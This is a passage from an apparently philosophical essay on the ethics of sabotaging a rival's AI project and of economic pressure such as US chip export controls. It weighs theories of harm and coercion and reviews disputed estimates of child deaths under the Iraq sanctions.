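An attack on the power supply may harm more than the AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues list power plants near data centers as possible targets. If a plant supplies only the data center, attacking it is much like attacking the computers. But if it also supplies a city, the government could keep the data center running and ration electricity to everyone else. The saboteur would then have to black out homes and clinics before the AI project lost any power. The Modern War Institute's *Data center warfare* raises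 the possibility that much of a country's economy will come to depend on a few dozen huge data center campuses. Attacking those campuses could then cause the same problem.

Under Walzer's rule that attackers must accept some disadvantage to spare civilians, a saboteur should also prefer a cyberattack that disables only the AI chips to a missile that destroys the building, even if the missile would cause a longer delay. If a shared building were the only possible target, warning its other customers to copy their data might give the attack away, but that is the kind of disadvantage Walzer means. A government that deliberately put its most dangerous AI project in the same building as its banks would share the blame for any harm to them, but the saboteur would still have a duty to be careful.

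A state that really relied on denial could also offer some of the compensation itself. It might share medical AI with the rival's hospitals, or sell the rival's companies access to AI services at a low price, without giving them the means to rebuild the project. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine something similar at the end of their paper, with states developing superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and negotiating how to share the benefits. The saboteur would give something up by making such an offer, but it wouldn't weaken its threat. A state using economic pressure couldn't make the same offer, because its threat depends on the rival's people going without these benefits.

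The economic harm from striking a given target can be either the aim of the threat or a side effect. An official might call frozen bank accounts an unfortunate side effect of striking a shared data center while counting on the fear of them to deter the rival, as Ramsey did with civilian deaths from nuclear strikes. Suppose the rival then moved its banks' systems to another building. An official who wanted only to stop the AI project would be relieved that an attack would now harm fewer people. Disappointment would show that she had been using the banks' customers as hostages.

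## Is losing future growth a harm?

An official who wants only to stop a rival's AI project may still leave the rival's people poorer than they would otherwise have been, even if they end up richer than they are today. Whether she has harmed them depends on what we compare their situation with, which philosophers call the baseline. The baseline could be how they fare now, how they would have fared if she had left the project alone, or what they have a right to.

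### An economy that grows at 3 percent instead of 5

Suppose a country's yearly income is 100 and would have grown by 5 percent a year for 20 years, reaching 265. If sabotage cuts growth to 3 percent, income reaches only 181, which is 32 percent below the faster path but 81 percent above today's level. At 3 percent, income would take another 13 years to reach 265. Over the 20 years, the country's people would earn about 700 less in total, or seven years' income at today's level.

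Compared with today, the sabotage hasn't harmed the average citizen, who has 81 percent more than before. Compared with the faster path, it has cost her almost a third of her income. (Much of the dispute over how many Iraqi children died under sanctions also comes from choosing between the past and a forecast.)

If the baseline is what people have a right to, the size of the loss depends on what that right covers. People with a right to whatever they would earn without foreign interference have lost 84. If they have a right only to food, medicine and shelter, and everyone still has those, they have lost nothing they were owed. And if the extra growth would have come from a project that endangered other countries, they may never have had a right to that growth.

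The faster path is also only a forecast, and proponents of MAIM would dispute it. If the project had a 32 percent chance of ending in a disaster that left the country with nothing, letting it continue would yield about 180 on average, no better than the slower path. Most people would then prefer the slower path, because it is safer.

### What philosophers count as harm

The best-known account of harm holds that an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it, so it would measure lost growth against the forecast. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, objects that this account counts some events as harmful when they are not. In one of her examples, Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had never tried the clubs, but on Unruh's view he has only missed out on a present and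 has not been harmed.

The account also overlooks some harms. If Al breaks Tim's nose, and somebody else would have broken it anyway, Tim is no worse off than he would have been, but his nose is still broken. Similarly, if two governments were each ready to sabotage the same data center, the one that did it could say it had made no difference.

Unruh proposes that people suffer harm if they are badly off or if their well-being is lower than before. A brilliant professor who takes a drug and loses a few IQ points suffers harm, though she is still brilliant. Someone born with a painful condition also suffers harm, though his well-being was never higher.

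On this view, a comfortable family whose income rises by 81 percent instead of 165 percent has suffered no harm, but a poor family may have. Suppose a family's income is 60, the poverty line is 90, and its income grows as fast as the country's. It would escape poverty after about eight years at 5 percent growth, but would need almost fourteen at 3 percent. Unruh discusses a doctor who gives a patient a drug that delays his recovery. The drug doesn't make him ill, but it makes the harm worse by prolonging his illness. Lost growth likewise makes the harm of poverty worse by keeping the family poor for longer. If lower incomes also cause deaths, some of the harm would be irreversible.

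This may seem too lenient towards the saboteur. Suppose Batman posts the clubs to Robin, and a neighbour intercepts the parcel and throws it in the river. Robin has as many clubs as he had yesterday, but he has a complaint against the neighbour that he wouldn't have against Batman for keeping them. Unruh can allow for this because she separates being in a harmed state from being harmed by somebody, and she thinks the forecast is more helpful for judging the second. The comfortable family could therefore say the saboteur wronged them, even though they are doing well.

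The philosopher Thomas Pogge rejects both the past and the forecast as baselines for harm. Writing about world poverty in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, he instead compares how the poor fare with how anyone would fare under just institutions, which at a minimum must fulfil human rights as far as reasonably possible. To those who answer that poverty has been declining, he replies that American slaves in 1845 would have had just as strong a claim to freedom even if their food had been getting better and their owners had been whipping them less.

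A saboteur can't answer every complaint by pointing out that incomes rose from 100 to 181. The slaves had a right to freedom whatever the trend was, but it is much less clear that anybody has a right to 5 percent growth. Pogge's minimum protects the poor family but does little for a software engineer who would have been even richer. Pogge also insists on looking at individuals, because a country's average income can rise while most of its people get poorer. The growth lost when an AI project is sabotaged might have gone mainly to a few shareholders, or it might have paid for rural clinics.

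### Threats and offers

The choice of baseline also affects whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. A robber who will hurt you unless you hand over your wallet is threatening you, because people can normally keep their wallets and their health. A travel agent who will give you a holiday only if you pay is making an offer, because people don't normally get holidays for free.

Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) started most of the modern debate about coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he compared a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, then one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does as he is told. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but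 a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that when the predicted and morally required courses of events differ, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

Suppose the United States told China that it would sell advanced chips to Chinese buyers only if Chinese laboratories accepted inspections. In early 2022, when such sales were routine, this would have been a threat, because refusing would have left China worse off than usual. After four years of export controls, the same proposal would sound like an offer. But it would be strange if a government could turn a threat into an offer just by carrying it out for long enough. Similarly, a slave owner who has made beatings normal shouldn't get credit for generosity when he offers to stop them on some condition.

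A proposal that would reduce a rival's future growth may not be a threat. According to the teaching notes *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a worse offer. Alan Wertheimer instead counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually because it would violate a right. He adds that a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. If China has no right to buy American chips, refusing to sell them is not a threat by his standard, however much growth China loses.

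A government that says it will wreck a data center unless its rival accepts inspections is making a threat by almost any standard. Rivals don't normally blow up each other's buildings, and in most circumstances they have no right to. But if the project were dangerous enough to justify the sabotage, Wertheimer's view would imply that the threat wasn't coercive. That sounds odd, and Kiener reports that other philosophers avoid this conclusion by accepting that coercion can be legitimate, as when a police officer tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot.

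Some offers may be coercive too. Kiener describes Zimmerman's example of someone who offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing her from looking for a better one. A government would be doing much the same if it sold its rival only weaker chips while stopping other countries from selling the rival better ones.

### Withholding chips and wrecking computers

A government could refuse to sell its rival chips, break a contract to deliver them, or blow up a data center full of them. Suppose each would reduce the rival's income in 20 years from 265 to 181. Someone who cares only about results would judge all three equally bad, unless they had other effects, such as killing workers. Most people think blowing up the data center needs far more justification than refusing to sell.

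The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* traces this idea to Philippa Foot, who argued that our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to other people's help. Warren Quinn added that a person's body isn't really his own if others may use it whenever they would gain more than he would lose. Fiona Woollard extends the argument to belongings. Destroying a rival's data center intrudes on the rival's property, while requiring an American company to hand over chips it owns would intrude on the company's.

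James Rachels doubted that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get rid of him. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and watches him drown. Jones seems just as wicked as Smith. A government that withheld chips purely to keep another country poor might be as malicious as one that bombed that country's computers.

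Quinn answers that the distinction affects how much justification an act needs, rather than how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. The police need less reason than your neighbours do to enter your home against your will, but if they break in for no reason, it is at least as bad as if a neighbour did. A modest security concern might therefore justify refusing to sell chips but not sabotage, and spite would justify neither.

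Breaking a contract is harder to classify. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, suggests that withdrawing help counts as killing if the help was complete and worked by itself, but as letting die if it still needed further contributions. Installed chips are complete in this sense, so disabling them remotely would be much like smashing them. Next year's deliveries still depend on the seller, so cancelling them looks more like withholding help. But the buyer may have built a facility for those chips and turned down another supplier. If so, the broken promise leaves the buyer worse off than if the seller had refused at the start, and the seller should at least pay for that loss.

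### American controls on chips for China

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said then that China was using such technology for human rights abuses and for advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls more broadly, as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to build frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes, in a struggle that is economic as well as military.

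If the controls are meant partly to win an economic contest, some of China's lost growth is intended rather than a side effect. A licensing office can hardly separate the economic aim from the military one, because the same chips have both commercial and military uses.

The controls have widened, but they have more gaps than the written rules suggest. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. Chinese companies could also rent time abroad on chips they couldn't legally buy.

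A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this renting. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there. It is an interim rule, open for public comment until January 19, 2027.

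Much of this is withholding, since American companies keep their chips and nobody damages anything in China. But the rule also binds non-American companies, because it covers American chips wherever they are, even inside foreign-made equipment. A Malaysian company that bought its chips years ago may need permission to pass them on to a data center that serves a Chinese customer.

The rule also affects services that Chinese companies already use. Data centers that provide them with significant computing must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". A Chinese laboratory might lose access to the computers it uses halfway through a training run. Cutting it off is closer to breaking a contract than to declining to sign one. But the data center has to supply power and maintenance each day, so on McMahan's test, stopping is still a withdrawal of help. Three months' notice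 makes this easier to defend than doing it overnight.

There is little good evidence of how much these restrictions cost China. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of China's yearly output, and some of the loss falls on the companies that rent out the chips. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China anyway.

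Neither figure measures lost growth, which could be much larger or close to nothing. If the controls reduced annual growth from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, China would be about 2 percent poorer after 20 years than without them. To estimate the loss, an economist would have to work out what Chinese companies would have done with the chips and how far the controls have pushed them to develop good chips of their own.

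### The right to development

Chinese officials describe the controls as a violation of rights. In October 2022 a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony". In April 2024, according to the ministry, President Xi Jinping told President Biden by telephone that China would not "sit back and watch" if the United States insisted on containing its high-tech development and "depriving China of its legitimate right to development".

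In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Right to Development, which describes development as a human right of "every human person and all peoples" and gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. The United States cast the only vote against. Like other Assembly declarations, the declaration is not a binding treaty.

Such a right could be a right against interference or a right to receive help. A right against interference would give China a strong objection to sabotage, which would destroy what Chinese people had built for themselves. It would give China a weaker objection to an American company's refusal to sell, though it might apply to American pressure on a willing seller in Malaysia. A right to receive help would apply to ordinary refusals too, but few governments accept a duty to sell their best technology to a military rival. China doesn't seem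 to accept one either, since it has restricted its own exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons.

The declaration also makes the human person the central subject of development. On that reading, the rural patient who would have received a better diagnosis has the strongest complaint, much stronger than a complaint that China as a nation should have grown faster. Her own government could be partly to blame if it used the chips it had for surveillance. But that wouldn't excuse a foreign government that could easily have licensed chips for hospitals and chose not to.

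### Is second place a loss?

In September 2022, shortly before the first controls, US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Unlike income, a lead can't belong to two countries at once.

Suppose that in 20 years China's income could be either 181 while America's is 170, or 265 while America's is 300. China is ahead only in the first case, but a Chinese nurse would be much better off in the second, where she could afford a bigger flat and better care for her parents. Losing the lead may hurt her pride, but it does her no other harm. A government that complains only of losing its rank therefore hasn't yet shown that anyone is worse off.

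It would reply that rank brings security. MAIM is based on the fear that a state with far better AI could dominate the others, and the nurse's 265 is worth less if a foreign government can threaten it at any time.

The fear is reasonable, but equally so on both sides. If falling behind makes China insecure, it does the same to the United States, so security can't give both a right to be first. At most, each has a claim not to be at the other's mercy, and both claims could be met if neither country was far ahead in military AI. The argument also applies only to technologies that could give one country that kind of power over the other. It doesn't justify the United States keeping China behind in reading X-rays, or in most of the other work that would improve the nurse's life.

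### People who are not yet born

Slower growth could also affect people who don't exist yet. Even if growth returned to 5 percent after the 20 years, the country would remain 32 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been, so later generations would be poorer too.

It is hard to say whether losing future growth harms people who are not yet born. A country's growth affects where people work, whom they marry and when they have children, and a couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. Suppose growth slows and a woman is born 40 years from now. Had the country grown faster, her parents might never have met, and somebody else would have been born. She can't complain that faster growth would have made her richer, because she would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem,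 2012) lists it among the main objections to measuring harm by what would otherwise have happened.

Comparing her with her own past doesn't help either, since she was never better off. That leaves asking whether she is badly off or lacks something she has a right to. On Unruh's account, she suffers harm if she grows up hungry, whoever else might have been born instead, but not if she grows up in a comfortable flat.

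Over the first 20 years, the problem is smaller than it looks, because everybody who will be over 20 at the end of that period is already alive. A five-year-old whose country grows more slowly will be the same person at 25, but with less money than he would otherwise have had. Most of the early loss falls on people who are already alive.

Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), suggested comparing the two populations that could be born later. If both would be the same size, it is worse for the worse-off population to exist, even though no particular person has a complaint. By that standard, slower growth is a loss to the future, though it is harder to call it a wrong done to someone.

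Supporters of sabotage need a similar argument if they appeal to future generations. If a rival's superintelligence killed everyone, the people who would have lived in 2150 would never exist, and it is doubtful that anyone can harm a person who never exists. Supporters could answer that a future full of people with good lives is better than an empty one. But by that reasoning, the poorer lives that sabotage would bring about also count against it, although extinction would be far worse.

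## Did sanctions kill children in Iraq?

If making a country poorer also kills people, a threat to its prosperity is a threat to lives. The best-known example is Iraq, where UN sanctions probably killed some children. For years many people believed the sanctions had killed half a million, but the surveys behind that figure were almost certainly wrong, and later surveys show only a slight rise in child mortality.

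The UN Security Council imposed the sanctions in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and lifted them in May 2003. Official records are too incomplete to show how many children died in between. According to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, a study in 2002 found that only 15 percent of under-five deaths were on the civil register. Researchers therefore had to rely on surveys, in which interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask each woman when her children were born and whether any have died. Researchers use the answers to estimate the under-five mortality rate, the number of deaths of children under five per 1,000 live births.

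### Surveys under Saddam Hussein

The International Study Team, a group of researchers, carried out the first large survey in August and September 1991, six months after the Gulf War. The team worked independently of the Iraqi government, and most of its interviewers were Jordanian university students (Spagat, 2010, *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions*). They recorded 16,076 births and 768 deaths. The estimated under-five mortality rate rose from about 43 per 1,000 live births before 1991 to 128 in the first eight months of 1991. This implied 46,900 excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected if the earlier rate had continued.

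Those eight months included the war, two uprisings and a mass flight of refugees, so the survey can't isolate the effect of sanctions. The rise was also steepest in the Kurdish north, where the government was fighting rebels. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) argues that the survey probably understated mortality before the war and overstated it in 1991.

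In 1995 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed Baghdad, this time with interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government. Spagat gives the child mortality rates as 40.6 before sanctions and 198.2 afterwards, while Dyson and Cetorelli give 33 and 245. Sarah Zaidi, the principal researcher, and a co-author applied the increase in Baghdad to the whole country, attributed all of it to sanctions and estimated that 567,000 children had died as a result.

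Zaidi returned in 1996 and added an international supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer to each team. They revisited about a third of the original neighbourhoods, where they confirmed nine of the deaths reported in 1995 and couldn't fully confirm 65 others. The new survey put the rate at 38. In 1997 she went back to 26 women who had apparently changed their stories. Nine returned to their first account and 13 kept to their second. Some of the "deaths" turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths. Zaidi partly retracted her estimate and concluded that the true rate lay between the 1995 and 1996 results. She later told Spagat she guessed that some Iraqi interviewers had recorded deaths that never happened.

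The retraction got much less attention than the claim. *Unsanctioned Suffering*, a 1996 report by the human rights group CESR, had already repeated the claim, putting the excess deaths at over 500,000. In May 1996 Lesley Stahl of CBS asked Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the United Nations, whether the deaths of half a million children were a price worth paying. Albright called it a very hard choice, but said "we think the price is worth it". She later regretted not challenging the figure.

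UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran a much bigger survey in 1999. *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (Ali and Shah, 2000) describes interviews with 23,105 women in the centre and south, which Saddam Hussein's government controlled, and 14,035 in the Kurdish north, which the government had left in 1992. The interviewers were junior doctors and recent medical graduates. The Iraqi government supplied those in the centre and south, and the Kurdish authorities supplied those in the north. In the centre and south, under-five mortality had apparently risen from 56 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99, while in the north it had fallen from 80 to 72.

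An independent panel reviewed the survey and found no problems. UNICEF's executive director said that if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s, 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998. The earlier half-million figure now had the support of a large and apparently careful survey.

### Two baselines

That number depends on a guess about what child mortality would have been without war and sanctions. Blacker, Jones and Ali (2003), in *Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq*, tried two guesses with the UNICEF data. One was that mortality would have stayed at its 1986–90 level, about 63 per 1,000 nationally, and the other was that it would have kept falling as it had since 1974.

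The survey estimated a national child death rate of about 126 in 1998. Against a baseline of 63, half of those deaths were excess. If the rate had instead kept falling on its earlier trend, it would have been about 42 by then, which makes two-thirds of the deaths excess.

Blacker and colleagues' abstract gives the totals for 1991 to 1998 as 400,000 and 500,000. Other writers quote 380,000 and 480,000, which round to the same numbers. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* presents 380,000 to 480,000 as a range with 95 percent certainty. That is a mistake, because the gap between the two totals comes from different assumptions, not sampling error.

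Two later studies also used both a constant and a declining baseline. A working group for the UN inquiry into Oil-for-Food, a programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, did the first in 2005. Tim Dyson, a demographer at the London School of Economics, did the second. *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (Dyson, 2006) gives both sets of results.

| Estimate | Years | Excess deaths if mortality had stayed constant | Excess deaths if mortality had kept falling |
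|---|---|---|---|
| Blacker and colleagues | 1991–1998 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| UN working group | 1991–1996 | 45,000 | 68,000 |
| Dyson | 1991–2003 | 670,000 | 880,000 |

The years differ, but that explains little of the gap. The working group simply didn't believe the UNICEF survey.

### How the half-million figure collapsed

The working group relied mainly on a 1997 Iraqi census, which American officials obtained only after the 2003 invasion. The census asked women how many children they had borne and how many were still alive. From the answers, the group estimated that under-five mortality had risen from 85 in the late 1980s to just 95 in 1991–96. It said the Iraqi government might have tampered with UNICEF's data.

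Dyson called this far-fetched. Faking such a survey would take considerable demographic skill, and the expert panel had found nothing wrong. The census also had serious weaknesses. It didn't record when children had died, and 3.5 percent of married women left the question about surviving children blank, compared with 1.5 percent ten years earlier. The working group assumed that most of those women had lost no children.

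Dyson suspected the opposite because of food rationing. Each household received a monthly ration for every member, so a mother whose baby died could keep collecting the baby's share if nobody found out. This gave her a good reason not to tell a census official about the death. Blacker, Ali and Jones also defended their estimates in a 2007 reply, where they attributed the disagreement to different data and assumptions.

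At that point the higher estimates were still quite reasonable. Three new surveys then changed the picture, all of them taken after Saddam Hussein had fallen:

- In 2004 Iraq's statistical office and the Norwegian research institute Fafo surveyed about 21,000 households, with money from the UN Development Programme. The organizers thought mothers were leaving out deaths, so they interviewed every household again. The rates were still low: 36 in 1990 and 38 in 1991.
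- In 2006 UNICEF and the new government's health ministry surveyed 18,000 households.
- In 2011 UNICEF and the ministry surveyed another 36,000.

All three put under-five mortality at around 40 deaths per 1,000 live births in the late 1990s, less than a third of UNICEF's 1999 figure for the centre and south. They show a slight rise between 1990 and 1991 but no sign of a doubling.

Dyson changed his mind about the 1999 survey, concluding in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009) that the Iraqi government had probably manipulated it. By 2017 he and Cetorelli were calling the deception "beyond doubt". They infer this from the mismatch between the surveys, and can only suggest that officials pressed the interviewers or altered the data afterwards. Still, the government had a strong motive, since it wanted the sanctions lifted, and it had supplied the interviewers.

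A comparison with the north makes manipulation much more likely than an honest mistake. In the north, where Saddam Hussein had no control over the interviewers, the Iraq Family Health Survey put under-five mortality in the late 1990s at 78 deaths per 1,000 live births, close to UNICEF's 68. In the centre and south, where he did have control, it put the rate at 56, less than half of UNICEF's 130.

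Some mothers probably hid deaths from all the later surveys because of their ration cards. But if the true rate was about 130 and the surveys found 40, mothers must have concealed roughly seven deaths in ten. In 2011 that would have included children who died in 1993 and would by then have been 18. It is hard to believe that so many women kept this up for so long, and Dyson, who originally made the concealment argument, no longer relies on it.

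The UN revised its estimates in 2009 and raised Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–2005 from 57 to 70. Yet in January 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, was still using the old figures. He told the Iraq Inquiry, which was investigating Britain's part in the 2003 invasion, that child mortality had been 130 before the invasion and was now 40, and said, "that's the result that getting rid of Saddam makes".

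Blair's officials had reason to doubt this. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Civilian casualties*, the Foreign Office warned in February 2003 that no truly reliable figures existed and that the survey had relied on the regime's "help". An official in Blair's office passed him the figures for Saddam Hussein's territory without the warning. UN estimates now put the rate at 42 per 1,000 in 2003 and 37 in 2010, a fall of about 5 per 1,000, not 90. Spagat points out that Albright had in effect accepted responsibility for deaths that Blair later claimed credit for ending.

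### Children whom progress would have saved

Child mortality barely fell in Iraq while it was falling fast in neighbouring countries. If it would have fallen further without war and sanctions, some children died who would otherwise have lived, even though the later surveys show no jump in the rate.

Emersberger made this argument in an online exchange with Spagat. Under-five mortality in Saudi Arabia fell from 44 in 1991 to 26 in 1998, and he calculated that if Iraq had kept pace, over 100,000 fewer children would have died there between about 1990 and 2002. Spagat answered that Iraq had been falling behind long before sanctions. In 1980 Iraq's rate was 69 and Saudi Arabia's was 89, but by 1990 Saudi Arabia's was lower.

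Emersberger replied that the total is about the same if Iraq is compared only with its own past. Iraq's rate fell by a third in the 1980s, from 69 to 46 deaths per 1,000 births, despite an eight-year war with Iran. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would have averaged about 36 between 1991 and 2002. If it stayed at 46, an extra 10 children died for every 1,000 births. Dyson's 2006 estimates imply about 10.8 million births in those years, which makes roughly 110,000 extra deaths. The UN estimates in the Iraq Inquiry's report show a slow decline, from 55 in 1989 to 46 in 1999, and would make the total somewhat lower.

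The later surveys, however, imply few or no excess deaths when measured against the constant baseline. The choice of baseline matters far more now than it did in 2003, when it changed the total by only about a quarter. The declining baseline seems fairer, since Iraq's neighbours kept improving and nothing suggests that Iraq had reached a natural limit. But nobody can know how fast Iraq would have improved under a ruler who had started two wars in ten years.

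Another estimate falls between these figures and the old ones. In *Morbidity and mortality among Iraqi children*, Garfield (1999) used a statistical model to predict child mortality from other social indicators, and estimated at least 100,000 excess deaths and more likely 227,000. But his model put under-five mortality in 1996 at 80 or more per 1,000 live births, about twice what the later surveys found.

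### Sanctions, bombing and Saddam Hussein's government

The figure of roughly 100,000 deaths covers everything that held Iraq back, so sanctions caused only some of them. Spagat thinks it is risky to say how many deaths any one cause accounts for, although he thinks sanctions caused a lot of pain and were a bad idea.

From August 1990 to January 1991, Iraq was under sanctions but not yet at war. Before the sanctions, it had imported about 70 percent of its food. Prices rose, food ran short and malnutrition increased. Dyson mentions a re-analysis of the 1991 survey which suggests that child mortality may have started to rise in those months. This evidence is weak, but it comes closest to showing the effect of sanctions alone.

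The bombing then wrecked much of the country's electricity, water and sewage systems, and sanctions made them very hard to repair. Gordon argued in a 2020 article for the Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP) that sanctions would not necessarily have been catastrophic without the bombing. Suppose a bomb destroys a pumping station, officials in New York hold up the new generator for a year, and a baby dies from drinking dirty water. She might have lived if either the bombing or the delay hadn't happened, but adding her death to separate tolls for war and sanctions would count it twice.

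Most of Gordon's article is about such delays. A Security Council committee had to approve almost every contract, and any member could put one on hold. After the mid-1990s only the United States and Britain did this, and the United States was responsible for at least 90 percent of the holds. The committee allowed medicines but not the refrigerated trucks needed to keep them usable, and a water-treatment plant but not the generator to run it. Items were usually blocked because they might have military uses. In the summer of 2002 about $5.5 billion of goods were still on hold. When professional UN staff took over the process, they quickly removed most of the holds, which suggests that many had never been necessary.

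Gordon relies on reports of hunger and gives no count of deaths, so the discrediting of the UNICEF survey doesn't affect her account. In 2000 a UNICEF official told the committee that a quarter of children in the centre and south were chronically malnourished. Some of the malnutrition figures from this period also call for some caution, because the Iraqi government took part in the surveys that produced them.

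Saddam Hussein's government both helped and harmed its people. It began rationing food within weeks of the sanctions, and Gordon credits this with preventing a famine. In 1995 the ration provided only an estimated 1,093 calories a day, and people got perhaps 500 more from other sources. The ration also included infant formula for mothers who said they couldn't breastfeed, which Dyson thinks encouraged bottle-feeding when much of the water was unsafe. After the invasion, an Iraqi doctor told a journalist that officials had ordered his hospital to keep donated vaccines until they expired and then blame the UN on television. A child who caught measles as a result would be a victim of that order, even if the government issued it because of the sanctions.

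The worst repression came before the sanctions. In UNICEF's survey, child mortality in the Kurdish north rose from 72 in 1987 to 128 in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli attribute this mainly to the persecution of the Kurds, including the 1988 poison gas attack on the town of Halabja.

Oil-for-Food was meant to relieve the suffering. The Security Council approved it in April 1995, but negotiations with Baghdad took so long that the first food didn't arrive until March 1997. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme* reports that the programme eventually handled over $64 billion in oil sales and reversed a serious food crisis. The ration rose to about 2,000 calories in 1997. But 30 percent of the oil money went to reparations for the invasion of Kuwait, and Global Policy Forum, a campaign group, calculated in 2002 that less than $200 worth of goods per person was arriving each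 year. The committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) also faults the Security Council for leaving the programme's limits unclear and letting the Iraqi regime take too much initiative.

UNICEF's 1999 survey showed child mortality in central and southern Iraq rising to new highs between 1996 and 1998, even though the Oil-for-Food programme began during those years. Spagat counts this as another reason to doubt the survey.

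### The Kurdish north

When UNICEF published its results, defenders of sanctions blamed Saddam Hussein, arguing that children in the north were doing better even though the region was under the same sanctions. MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) was sceptical of this explanation and of Baghdad's, which ignored the regime's own role.

Ali and Shah list several advantages the north had: most of the country's rain-fed farmland, more open borders, 34 aid organizations compared with 11 in the rest of the country, and 22 percent more Oil-for-Food money per person. The extra money can't explain the early improvement, because child mortality in the north had already dropped to 68 by 1993, four years before the first deliveries. The end of the fighting and the other advantages might explain it. But the north had also lost its rations from Baghdad, and about a fifth of its people had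 been driven from their homes.

Later surveys have largely resolved this puzzle. If under-five mortality in the late 1990s was 56 per 1,000 live births in the centre and south and 78 in the north, children under Saddam Hussein's control were not dying at a higher rate than Kurdish children, and there is no large excess to blame on either him or the sanctions. The comparison with the north is now more useful for judging which survey to trust than for assigning blame for the deaths.

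### What Iraq can still support in a moral argument

People should no longer claim that sanctions killed half a million Iraqi children. Gordon's comparison of 237,000 child deaths with at most 20,000 Kuwaiti casualties also needs revising. If stalled progress caused 100,000 child deaths, sanctions would have to account for a fifth of them just to match the Kuwaiti figure. Sanctions may well have caused that many deaths, but the evidence can't establish it.

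Other objections to the sanctions, including the objection that they are a form of siege, don't depend on how many children died. Christiansen and Powers required that sanctions leave civilians with food, medicine and shelter. A country where most people depend on 1,093 calories a day and what little else they can find doesn't meet that requirement. Human Rights Watch (2000) quotes a UN panel which found that Iraqis would not have suffered such deprivation without the sanctions and the war, even if outsiders weren't to blame for all of it.

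Albright's answer is still troubling even if half a million children didn't die. She was wrong not to challenge the number, but she also defended the policy after being told it had killed that many, so she seems to have been willing to accept those deaths.

Iraq is much weaker evidence that making a country poorer will kill large numbers of its children. Ali and Shah cite estimates that Iraq's income per person fell from $3,510 in 1989 to $450 in 1996. If the later surveys are right, even a collapse that large raised child mortality only slightly, probably in large part because the government handed out food. A country that lost an AI project and grew at 3 percent instead of 5 would be in far less danger, unless the saboteurs also attacked its power and water supplies.

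Measuring the harm such sabotage does to ordinary people would require independent interviewers, because the injured government would have strong reason to exaggerate the harm and the saboteur to dismiss it. The Jordanian students who conducted interviews in Iraq in 1991 answered to neither side. A state that threatened its rival's economy could agree in advance to pay for interviewers like them.

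## Do economic losses elsewhere cause deaths?

Iraq's government fed its people through an economic collapse, but other governments might not, so it helps to look at more countries. Most studies that compare death rates across many sanctioned countries find that sanctions kill people. However, these studies don't measure how many people die simply because a country becomes poorer.

### Sanctions and mortality in 152 countries

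*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) gives the highest estimate, based on data from 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN caused 564,258 deaths a year in the decade to 2021, with a 95 percent interval from 367,838 to 760,677. About 106,000 people a year died in battle over the same period.

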